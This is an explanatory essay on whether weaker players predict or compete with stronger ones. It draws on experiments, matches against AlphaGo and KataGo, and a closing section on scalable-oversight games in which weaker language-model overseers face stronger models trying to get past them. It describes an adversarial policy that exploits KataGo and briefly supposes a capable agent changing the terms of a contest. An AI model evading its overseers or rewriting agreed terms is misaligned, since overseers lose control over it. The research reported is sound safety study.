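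Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, had 780 students play this game in groups of three for ten rounds, with a $6 prize in each round. The students first took a Raven test, a set of 60 puzzles about completing visual patterns. Gill and Prowse labelled the top half of scorers in each session "high ability" and the bottom half "low ability". Some groups contained only one type and others were mixed, and all the players knew their own type and their opponents' types.

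In the mixed groups, the two types picked almost the same numbers. Their averages over the ten rounds differed by 0.4, which could easily be chance. But the high-ability players earned $3.56 more, in a game where the average player earned $20. They earned 11 cents more in the first round and 79 cents more in the last. As with the chess networks, small differences in choices went with much larger differences in results.

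Gill and Prowse then estimated how many steps of reasoning the players used. High-ability players averaged 1.76 steps in mixed groups and 1.97 when all their opponents were also high-ability, so they reasoned further against stronger opponents. Low-ability players didn't reason any further when they knew they faced stronger opponents. They averaged 1.63 steps against each other and 1.52 in mixed groups, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

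Gill and Prowse simulated what players would have earned with the best number of steps for their group. Low-ability players earned $5.75 less than that when they played each other and $7.75 less in mixed groups, while high-ability players earned about $4.60 less in either case. These shortfalls, a form of regret, are the most direct evidence here that a weaker player loses more from poor prediction when the opponents are stronger.

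However, the low-ability players may have partly given up. In groups of only low-ability players, an estimated 66% moved up a step during the game, so they were evidently able to learn it. In mixed groups, only 28% moved up. Gill and Prowse suggest that earning less than their opponents may have demotivated these players.

### What people do when they know an opponent is sophisticated

Someone who uses only two steps of reasoning may be capable of more. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game that makes each further step very easy. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20. The obvious request is 20, the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on.

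Of 108 economics students who played this version, 6% requested 20, 12% requested 19, 30% requested 18 and 32% requested 17. About three-quarters were therefore one to three steps from the obvious answer, 20. Only one student described four steps of reasoning in the written explanations, and nobody described more.

A player who knew these percentages could calculate the best request. Asking for 17 brings 17 shekels plus a 30% chance of 20 more, or 23 on average. Asking for 20 guarantees 20, and asking for 15, five steps down, brings only about 16 on average. The best request, 17, was also the most common. Every possible strategy is known in advance, as in rock-paper-scissors, so even a vastly more capable agent that knew only that its opponent was one of these students could do no better than ask for 17.

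*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) distinguishes how many steps ahead a player can reason from how many they use when choosing a move. In its model, people reason another step if they expect it to be worth the mental effort, so higher stakes lead to deeper reasoning. They then choose a move based on how far they expect their opponent to reason. For example, a player who understands five steps may use only three against someone who seems likely to stop at two.

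Adjusting to a stronger opponent is harder. A player who can follow only two steps of reasoning can't work out the best reply to someone who takes four, even after learning that the opponent is brilliant. Alaoui and Penta found support for their model in experiments with the 11–20 game. In *Reasoning about others' reasoning*, a later paper with Janezic, they found that many players reached their own limit under some conditions, but that players' choices generally depended on both their limits and their beliefs about the opponent.

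This could explain why only the high-ability players in the number-guessing game adjusted to their opponents. But weaker players can adjust if they are capable of more steps of reasoning than they usually use. Gill and Prowse cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which inexperienced undergraduates used more steps when playing against graduate students who knew the game.

Even if you know that someone is an expert, you may not know what they will do. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to stop and keep the larger share of a growing pot. Reasoning backwards from the last turn implies that the first player should stop at once. Chess players are used to this kind of reasoning, so you might predict that grandmasters would stop. Gill and Prowse describe a field experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij in which 69% of chess players stopped at the first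 opportunity, including every grandmaster who moved first. In a close replication by Levitt, List and Sadoff, only 4% did, and none of them were grandmasters.

### Predicting people with less skill

In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds asked people how long beginners would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to the e-learning company OpenSesame, experts' predictions were very poor, and the more expert they were, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds called this the curse of expertise. We might have expected experts to predict well, since someone who knows more could in principle work out what a less knowledgeable person would do.

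Knowing one answer can have a similar effect. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others' knowledge* describes four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers. People's own knowledge consistently distorts such estimates, and earlier research found that explicit warnings didn't reduce the distortion.

Stockfish also predicts human moves poorly. Predicting a weaker person's mistakes requires some knowledge of how beginners think. Experts may have forgotten this, and Stockfish was built without it. In Hinds's task, a person with moderate experience would have predicted beginners' performance better than an expert.

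### Recognising skill above one's own

*Unskilled and unaware of it* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) includes a study of whether people notice that someone else is better than they are. In the study, 84 Cornell students took a 20-question grammar test. Weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back to mark five other students' tests. On their own tests, the bottom group had averaged 9.2 correct answers and the top group 16.4.

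The bottom group's marks were off by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with 1.8 for the top group. The correlation between marks and true scores was 0.37 for the bottom group and 0.66 for the top group. So the weaker students could tell good tests from bad ones to some extent, but much less reliably than the stronger students.

Seeing better work also didn't lead the bottom group to lower their estimate of their own level. Before marking, they thought on average they had done better than 61% of their peers. Afterwards they thought 65%, though the true figure was about 10%. The top group raised their estimate from 70% to 80%, closer to their true 89%, apparently because they had assumed that other people found the questions as easy as they did. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, reports the same difference among medical students who watched videos of others interviewing patients.

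In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, Dunning describes a later experiment in which he asked people to estimate other students' scores on a logic test. They were accurate about a student who got four out of 20 questions right, but on average they thought a student with a perfect score had got only 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates didn't help.

Dunning's explanation is that if you have the wrong answer to a question, you will mark the right answer wrong. Suppose you got 12 of 20 questions right and grade other tests using your own answers as the key. A perfect test will match your answers on those 12 questions and differ on the other eight, so you will give it 12. Someone who got 18 right will give it 18. The error in grading a perfect test therefore equals the number of questions the grader got wrong. When you grade a very weak test, you mark some right answers wrong but also give credit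 for mistakes you share, and these errors partly cancel.

Uncertainty alone would also lower people's estimates of a perfect score, because nobody can guess higher than 20. But it should tend to make them overestimate the score of a student with only four right answers, and Dunning says they didn't.

Asking more people may not solve the problem. Dunning (2015) warns in *On Identifying Human Capital* that a group can settle on the wrong idea if too few of its members recognise the best one. But teaching can help. In another experiment, the people who did worst on a logic test thought they were around the 55th percentile when they were at the 12th. After a 20-minute lesson on solving such problems, they lowered their estimates by 19 points, although the lesson came from someone who already knew the answers.

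Critics dispute how much of Dunning's work on self-assessment reflects a special blindness among unskilled people. An article in Scientific American argues that very few people are truly unskilled and unaware, and that the original experiment showed only that most people think they are better than average. In *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning replies to the related charge that the effect is just statistical noise, saying that researchers have examined it using established corrections for noise. The dispute matters less for the marking experiments, which compared people's judgments of others with the others' true scores.

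### Do the errors grow with the gap?

People seem to make larger errors in judging how much better someone is when the skill gap is larger. They recognised poor work but underrated perfect work by about a third, and the weakest judges made the largest errors. There is less evidence that a larger gap also makes it harder to predict what someone will do. Weaker players lost more against stronger opponents in the number-guessing game, but we can't tell from their numbers alone whether they predicted badly or stopped trying.

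Forecasts of the result can become more accurate as the gap grows, provided there is some public measure of skill. Dunning cites a recent study in which chess players thought their ratings understated their true ability, by up to 180 points on average. Suppose you overrate yourself by 180 points but believe your opponent's rating. The Elo formula then gives these expected scores:

| Opponent's true lead in rating points | Your true expected score | The score you expect |
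|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 74% |
| 200 | 24% | 47% |
| 400 | 9% | 22% |
| 800 | 1% | 3% |

Your forecast is off by 24 percentage points against an equal opponent but by only two against one rated 800 points higher, because your overconfidence barely affects the forecast when the gap is large enough. Without a rating, you would have to estimate the gap yourself, and the students in the bottom quarter of the grammar test thought they had outscored most of the people who had outscored them. In Arbital's example, you already know that Deep Blue is the better player, but with an unfamiliar agent, finding out which of you is better may be the hardest part.

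All these gaps are small compared with the ones Vinge had in mind. The high-ability players in the number-guessing game scored only 7 points higher than the low-ability players on the 60-point Raven test, and all the players were students at the same university. Winnings in the mixed groups were split about 54% to 46%. As a chess score, that would correspond to a gap of roughly 30 Elo points, although a three-player guessing game isn't strictly comparable with chess. The McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg networks covered a gap of 800 points. The grammar students differed more, with 9 correct answers against 16, but their test had a maximum score and an answer key that anyone could learn to understand.

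## Matches between a stronger player and teams with more time and tools

In those experiments, people worked alone and with little help against better reasoners. Some of the world's best chess and Go players have faced large teams, or have joined a team to play a superhuman program. If unpredictability grows gradually with the capability gap, extra people, time and computers should make up for some of the difference in skill. A team can use this help to foresee the stronger player's moves or to find good replies after seeing them.

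### Kasparov against the World

On 21 June 1999, Garry Kasparov began a chess game against the World Team, which anyone with an internet connection could join. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, says he moved every 48 hours, and the team then had 24 hours to vote on a reply. More than 58,000 people voted at least once. Four coaches aged 14 to 19, all strong players, each recommended a move. Team members could also discuss the position on a bulletin board and analyse it with computers. Kasparov sometimes had help from two other strong players.

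Most voters did little analysis. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that voting grew to about 5,000 and that at least 90% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. A core of 10 to 20 regular analysts formed on the bulletin board. Irina Krush, a coach who was 15 and already the US women's champion, linked them to everyone else. She constantly updated a tree of suggestions and refutations, exchanged ideas with grandmasters, and published detailed arguments for her recommendations. Michael Nielsen notes that the team played her choice on every move from 10 to 50, even when the other three coaches disagreed.

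Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. Computers later proved that the position was still a theoretical draw after move 50, but the team made its losing mistake on move 54. Krush recommended the losing move, relying partly on databases of simpler endgames, while another coach recommended a move that would have drawn. The chess engines of 1999 were bad at this kind of endgame, so the team could not rely on them for the moves that decided the game.

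Voting also caused trouble on move 58, when an email delay kept Krush's recommendation from many voters. They chose a move that people on the bulletin board knew would lose quickly. Krush's move would also have lost by then, but more slowly.

### What the team foresaw

*The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes what the team had prepared before many of Kasparov's moves. Together with the second part of the account, *Kasparov Versus the World*, it gives a rough record of how well the team anticipated his moves.

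| Kasparov's move | What the team expected | What the team did next |
|---|---|---|
| 10: retreats a knight | Krush had publicly suggested a different retreat, but had prepared for this one | Played her new queen move, which surprised Kasparov |
| 19: brings out a bishop | The analysts had considered it, but one of them realised late that it was stronger than he had thought | Dropped its first planned reply and found a better one |
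| 21: advances a pawn one square | This move | Played an aggressive reply |
| 34: offers to exchange bishops | Mostly a king move | Avoided the exchange |
| 35: puts his king in the corner | Almost everyone expected a different king move | Found an adequate defence overnight |

Kasparov's 35th move was the biggest surprise. It took his king away from the pawns that both sides were racing to promote, and Krush wondered whether Microsoft had transmitted it incorrectly. The move left a useful square free for Kasparov's rook and avoided a later check. It made all but one paragraph of the team's preparation useless.

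That paragraph came from an email that Kenneth Regan, the chess master behind the anti-cheating system, had sent the day before. He had considered this king move and shown that a natural pawn advance would soon lose by force. On the next turn, 37.1% of the voters still chose the pawn advance, which narrowly lost to a move with 37.7%.

Kasparov also had better information than the team. He revealed after the game that he had been reading its bulletin board, so he could see which of his moves it had prepared for. The surprise on move 35 may therefore be partly due to his knowledge of what the team expected. An earlier surprise, his choice of an opening he rarely played, had little to do with skill. He chose it to hide his preparation for a planned match against Viswanathan Anand.

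The team surprised Kasparov at least three times. On move 37 it found a defence he had overlooked, and he apparently abandoned the rook move he had planned. Krush thought the team could have drawn against the rook move, but later analysis found a win for Kasparov against her main defence. A surprise can therefore hurt a stronger player by leading them to abandon a plan that still works.

### Carlsen against the World

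Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, played a similar game in April and May 2025 against a team of about 143,000 people, with five coaches providing analysis for the team. Each side had 24 hours per move (Michigan Public, 2025). The game was freestyle chess, which randomises the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. Chess.com, the host, had told the team that Carlsen would almost definitely win, "by a wide margin".

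The game ended in a draw after 32 moves. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that voters cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move. On move 5, 35% of them wanted a bishop move that would have lost a piece. According to *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, that move led early in the vote until discussion persuaded enough people to switch. The better move won by 700 votes.

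On move 12, the team advanced a pawn. Carlsen was pleased, and one of the coaches said the team felt "demoralized" by its own move. But Carlsen had missed a follow-up three moves later that made the position equal. He and many of the team's members had therefore underestimated the move.

The team then became more organised. Members listed Carlsen's reasonable options, agreed on replies, and checked their own possible moves for any that would lose at once. They didn't have to guess which option he would choose, as long as they had an adequate answer to each. Carlsen said that after the opening the team "didn't give me a single chance".

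The forecast that Carlsen would win seems to have failed because it was based on his strength compared with individual players. Confidence about the result is justified only if we have correctly judged each side's strength, including that of a team that has never played together.

Large teams don't reliably draw against a stronger player through numbers alone. Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of internet voters in 1996. Carlsen won a game against a Norwegian crowd in 2014, and Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. For Carlsen's 2025 game, the coaches planned to guide the crowd more regularly than in Anand's game, following the example of the 1999 game (*Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World*). This may have helped, but the player and the form of chess also changed, so the comparison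 doesn't isolate the effect of coaching.

### Why discussion can help more than voting

Suppose five players each have a 30% chance of finding the right move in a difficult position, independently of the others. A majority will find it only 16% of the time, so voting does worse than asking one player. But at least one of the five will find it with probability

1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83

or 83% of the time. If that person can convince the others, discussion makes the group much better than any of its members.

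Krush's published analysis gave one person's discovery a chance of winning the vote, because chess players can often check a good move once somebody shows them why it works. A group helps less when all its players make the same mistakes. If the five players had identical training and always missed the same moves, the group would still find the right move only 30% of the time.

### Five champions against AlphaGo

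In May 2017, five Chinese world champions, Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang, played as a team against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten Lee Sedol the year before. DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaGo would adapt to their combined style. The players could talk during the game and, according to the American Go Association, try out variations on a separate board. AlphaGo won after 254 moves, the International Go Federation reports in *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*.

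This version of AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 4,858, about 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee. If each champion was as strong as the older version, one playing alone would have an expected score of about 0.2% under the Elo formula. Even if working together added 500 points, the team's expected score would be only about 3%. The team could therefore have lost even if discussion helped a lot.

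We also can't tell from AlphaGo's win how many of its moves the champions foresaw. They could have predicted most of them and still lost because of the rest. The networks for 1100- and 1900-rated chess players, for example, agree on most moves despite the gap in rating. Unlike the World Team in 1999, the champions had to work everything out in one sitting and had no program of comparable strength to check their ideas.

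### Amateurs with three computers

Good tools can make up for a much larger gap in personal skill. In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which people could play in teams and use any computers they liked. Several grandmasters entered with their own computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers.

Kasparov later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the pair won because their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions outweighed their opponents' better understanding of chess and, in some cases, more powerful machines. Without computers, an amateur rated 1700 could expect to score about 1% against a 2500-rated grandmaster. However, the grandmasters had computers too, so the tournament didn't test whether amateurs with computers can beat an agent stronger than any tool they have.

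Engines probably also helped the pair predict their opponents' moves. An engine's analysis includes the replies it ranks highest, and an opponent who consults a similar engine will often play them. The analysis would help less against an agent that evaluates positions differently from the engine, as Leela and Stockfish differ from each other.

More time also made a difference. In 2005, the grandmaster Michael Adams played six games against Hydra, one of the strongest chess computers of the day, losing five and drawing one. Arno Nickel, whose rating in ordinary play never exceeded 2128, played three games against Hydra by correspondence. With many months to think and engines to help him, he won two and drew the third. Nickel specialized in correspondence chess, so his ordinary rating understates his skill at it, but it's hard to imagine him doing so well in a single afternoon.

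### When nobody can win

Nickel could still beat a supercomputer because both sides made mistakes. In today's top-level correspondence chess, players have several days per move and may use engines, and nearly all games are draws. Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play, but players don't need to be perfect to draw because many positions have several moves that avoid losing.

If two correspondence players using engines draw 98 games out of 100 and the stronger one wins the other two, the stronger player scores 51%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of only 7 points. Without engines, one might be several hundred points better than the other. The engines make this difference in skill almost irrelevant to the result without removing it.

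Their moves can still be hard to predict. If five moves all lead to a draw, as can happen in tic-tac-toe, an observer may have no idea which one a player will choose, but a wrong guess doesn't matter because the result is the same.

Chess on the board thus seems to have stopped being a rich domain for these players, because finding better strategies now rarely changes the result, but it remains one for people playing without help. The frequent draws between well-equipped players don't show that an unaided person could draw with either of them.

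### How much thinking can replace skill

These matches changed the number of people, the time and the tools at once. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) looked more directly at how much extra thinking can replace skill. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of a board. The boards ranged from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, and the networks played each other to measure their strength.

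The networks' strength depended on how much computing power went into training and into searching for each move. Over most of the range, ten times as much training added about 500 Elo points. On the largest board, a network with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it did about 15 times as much searching. Applying that tradeoff repeatedly gives the following figures.

| Opponent's advantage in training | Rating gap with equal searching | Extra searching needed to catch up |
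|---|---|---|
| 10 times | About 500 points | 15 times |
| 100 times | About 1,000 points | 225 times |
| 1,000 times | About 1,500 points | 3,375 times |

The search needed therefore grows exponentially with the rating gap. A predictor might easily think 15 times as long as the agent, but 3,375 times as long would turn one minute into more than two days. The last row also goes beyond what Jones measured, since the largest search was 512 times the size of the smallest. For any one network, the benefit of searching further eventually levelled off.

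Performance improved smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether it would jump suddenly when a network discovered some key insight. A network with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. In a game where the highest random number wins, a player who draws twice as many numbers as their opponent also has a two-thirds chance of winning. Jones suggests that Hex players might similarly have pools of strategies whose size depends on their computing power.

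This supports the gradual view, at least for playing strength. Jones cautions that the smoothness could be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes work by Neumann and Gros that found a similar relationship between training and strength in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Searching also made the chess model Allie much stronger.

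A less-trained network that searches for longer may win as often as a better-trained one while choosing quite different moves. These figures are therefore a better guide to how much extra thinking someone needs to compete with a stronger agent than to how much they need to predict its moves.

### Having time to respond

The rules of chess and Go helped the teams because the stronger player had to wait for a reply after each surprising move, and everyone could see exactly what had changed on the board. The World Team could spend a night studying Kasparov's king move before it did any damage.

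If the team had instead had to commit to its next several moves in advance, almost all of its preparation would have been for the wrong king move, and the natural pawn advance would have lost by force. The team would have needed to foresee the surprise, which only Regan came close to doing.

People have less time in many real conflicts. A computer intruder can copy files before anyone notices, and a military opponent can make several moves in a row. Defenders can still prepare for many attacks at once without knowing which will come, much as Carlsen's opponents prepared replies to all his reasonable options. But if an attack they didn't consider succeeds immediately, working out the right response afterward won't help.

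## Go and chess programs that surpassed the best humans

Go and chess programs now play far better than any human, but their advantage is limited to the game. Their opponents know all the rules and can see the whole board, so if the best players still can't predict a program's moves, the main reason should be its skill.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Lee Sedol was one of the world's best players when he played five games against AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players normally avoided such moves because they let the opponent secure a lot of territory along the side. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), the commentators almost unanimously said that no human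 would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and eventually lost the game. DeepMind's engineers later found that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000.

The estimate came from one of AlphaGo's neural networks, which DeepMind had trained to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. Like the Maia chess networks, it gives every possible move a probability. It gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. The board had 325 empty points at the time, so a forecaster who knew only the rules and gave each point the same probability would have predicted the move better than the network did, with a surprisal of 8.3 bits.

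AlphaGo used the same network to suggest moves for its search. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, katbailey points out that move 37 must therefore have had a very high estimated value to overcome the low probability the network gave it. That value came partly from a second network, which estimated the chance of winning from each position, and partly from quick simulations of the rest of the game.

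The 1 in 10,000 figure is the network's estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, not of how likely a professional was to foresee AlphaGo playing it. The network made that estimate without looking ahead, and it had learned mainly from strong amateurs. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that the program had also rated at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo responded with a series of bad moves and lost, which shows that a weaker player can surprise a stronger one and win.

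Forecasts of the match result were also poor, because most observers hadn't yet realised which player was better. Lee Sedol expected to win in a landslide. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer also expected him to win, and Hajin Lee, a professional player, gave both sides an equal chance. They were judging AlphaGo by its games five months earlier against Fan Hui, the European champion, in which experts had found mistakes. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Even halfway through the second game, professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead, although AlphaGo's own estimate already strongly favoured it.

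### How many moves did professionals expect?

Move 37 is famous because it was surprising, so it isn't good evidence of how surprising AlphaGo's moves usually were. The program played about 517 moves in the match. In the first two games, observers singled out perhaps half a dozen of its 199 moves as strange or brilliant. They may also have failed to predict many others that seemed reasonable once played. Counting those would require professionals' predictions from before each move, and no record of such predictions seems to exist.

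Some of the surprise came from misunderstanding AlphaGo's objective. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Move 167 of the second game, for example, looked like a blatant mistake to commentators because it seemed to give Lee a chance to recover. A forecaster who knows the objective can expect slack-looking moves when the program is ahead, without becoming any better at Go.

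Professional Go players choose an AI's recommended move 28.5% of the time on average, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, studies with AI for more than ten hours a day but still matches its recommendation only 37.5% of the time.

These figures probably understate how predictable the programs are. An equally good move seems to count as a miss, and even strong chess engines of different families agree on only about half of their moves. A professional might also expect the program to start a complicated fight that the professional would avoid.

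### Grandmasters look for AlphaZero's moves

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses but that don't appear in human games. They then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could find the moves based on those ideas.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers recorded the activity inside its neural network for the continuation it preferred and for worse ones. They looked for simple patterns that were consistently stronger or weaker in the preferred continuation, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

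The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had chosen the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required that AlphaZero's games explain the concept better than human games did, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four positions per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

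| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. This apparent waste of time draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences around Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead, whereas without the weakness White would be losing.

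In another of AlphaZero's positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's exposed king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero withdraws the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The grandmasters would surely match AlphaZero more than 25% of the time in ordinary positions. To find difficult ideas, Schut and colleagues searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated only 75 Elo points apart, initially preferred different moves. The stronger version would score just 61% against the weaker one, so a player who is only slightly weaker can miss some of these moves, at least at first glance. No weaker players tried the same positions, so the study can't show how accuracy falls as the gap grows.

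The improvement after study is encouraging but uncertain. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, but the mixed results imply at least 0.3. Even then, the gain would be unlikely to arise by chance. But there was no control group, and the grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves, which would help them predict AlphaZero even if they hadn't understood the specific concepts.

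The grandmasters seem to have been more like the person from the eleventh century than like the dog, because they missed most of the moves at first but could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them. One called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". But AlphaZero supplied the solutions, so the study doesn't show that the grandmasters would have found these ideas on their own with more time.

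AlphaZero also shares much of its knowledge with human players. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, identified many human chess concepts from the activity of its network, although it was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activity for AlphaZero's games and for grandmasters' games. In one of the layers they studied, the activity for AlphaZero's games had about 5% more independent dimensions. This is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but it suggests that AlphaZero's play isn't completely foreign. Schut and colleagues speculate that AlphaZero differs from humans partly in giving less weight to the value of its pieces and switching more readily between the two sides of the board.

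### Playing with a head start

In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He started each with two extra stones on the board, worth about 17 points. In practice games he had never won with a two-stone handicap, only with three. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, ran on four graphics cards, and couldn't calculate during his turns.

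Shin lost the first game. He said afterwards that the third move had taken him completely by surprise, made all his preparation useless, and even made him want to ask for a restart. He made no serious mistakes in the opening, but his lead gradually shrank. On move 90 he made a slight error, and KataGo immediately exploited it.

For the second game, Shin chose a long, well-known opening sequence that filled much of the board. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that this left KataGo less open space in which to catch up. The opening in effect made the domain less rich, and Shin won by four and a half points. He won the third game by eleven and a half points, in what 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes as a mostly quiet contest over territory. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but a head start of about two stones was evidently enough to make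 the match competitive. Shin could win without predicting KataGo's best moves, as long as he limited how much ground they gained.

KataGo's reputation also affects how people play against it. When it starts a fight or leaves a group of stones undefended, opponents are almost certain that it has a good reply, so they tend to avoid the fight. This is sensible for the same reason that a surprising move by Deep Blue should lower your estimate of your chances of winning. But an opponent who always assumes the program's moves are sound will never exploit its mistakes.

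### A weakness that people can learn to exploit

KataGo has at least one serious weakness. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat it by playing the program repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses many stones.

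The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but it is otherwise bad at Go and loses easily to human amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three results, because the higher-rated player should always be the favourite. The attack also worked when KataGo searched much more than usual, up to ten million search steps per move. The extra search didn't help enough because KataGo misjudged the same kind of position throughout.

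One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs. He could win without predicting most of their moves because he only had to know that they would fail to detect the danger to the ring.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack, but this only partly worked. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers adapted their attacking program and won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developers added more examples, but another attack, with a larger and more elongated ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which was searching 65,536 steps per move. These attacks succeeded less often than the original, so the training probably made KataGo harder to attack. But KataGo still hadn't learned to reliably handle the shapes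 inside the rings, which people can handle easily.

This weakness undermines one part of Vingean uncertainty, the confidence that the smarter agent will win. Someone who knew only KataGo's record against professionals would have been almost certain, wrongly, that it would beat an amateur. An agent's average advantage is good evidence about the result only if its opponents haven't found a way to reach the positions it handles worst. General AI systems also have uneven abilities, but KataGo's are uneven even within the one game its developers built it to play.

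The attacker found the weakness by practicing extensively against a copy of the program that couldn't learn from its losses. People facing an unfamiliar agent may have no copy to practice against, and an agent that keeps learning could correct a mistake after the first few defeats. A predictable weakness is therefore most useful to an opponent who can test the agent privately before the contest.

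### What a closed board rules out

A Go program can place a stone on at most 361 points, so even AlphaGo's move 37 was one of a known set of possible moves. An agent outside a game can take actions that nobody has listed, such as combining two familiar tools in a way no one has tried. A forecaster who reserves some probability for unlisted actions may still not know what to prepare for.

The players also can't hide anything about the position. Lee could see every stone AlphaGo could see, so he knew that an odd move didn't depend on a secret. In a negotiation, a more skilled opponent may also know about a rival offer, which makes it much harder to tell how much of the surprise comes from skill.

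Finally, the rules of Go and chess stay fixed during a game. Shin's two extra stones were useful because KataGo could not remove them, extend its 20 seconds per move or persuade the organisers to change the terms. In a contract negotiation, a more capable agent may be able to change the deadline, bring in another party or redefine what is being negotiated. A head start that was large enough under the original terms could then disappear before the weaker side could use it.

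## Experiments with language models of unequal ability

Researchers can pair any language model with any other and repeat the contest as often as they like, which they can't do with chess grandmasters. Language models also write free text instead of choosing from a fixed set of moves. Most experiments with unequal models test whether the weaker model can beat the stronger one or judge how good it is. Only a few test whether the weaker model can predict what the stronger one will do.

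### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play games between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. Each model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

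They expected a model's skill at a game, R, to depend on its general rating, g, like this:

R(g) = R₁ if g ≤ g₁

R(g) = R₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂

R(g) = R₂ if g ≥ g₂

The curve is flat at both ends and rises in between. Below a general ability of g₁, a model is too weak to play sensibly, and becoming slightly smarter doesn't help. Above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill.

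Suppose α is 2 and the slope runs from 1150 to 1300. Two models rated 1200 and 1250 in general ability are then 100 points apart in the game, so the weaker one has an expected score of 36%. Two models rated 1320 and 1370 have the same gap in general ability but are equally good at the game, because both ratings are above 1300.

Engels and colleagues tested the curve on Counting-to-21, in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. If the opponent adds 3, for example, the first player adds 2. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' results roughly followed the predicted curve, levelling off once the models found this strategy.

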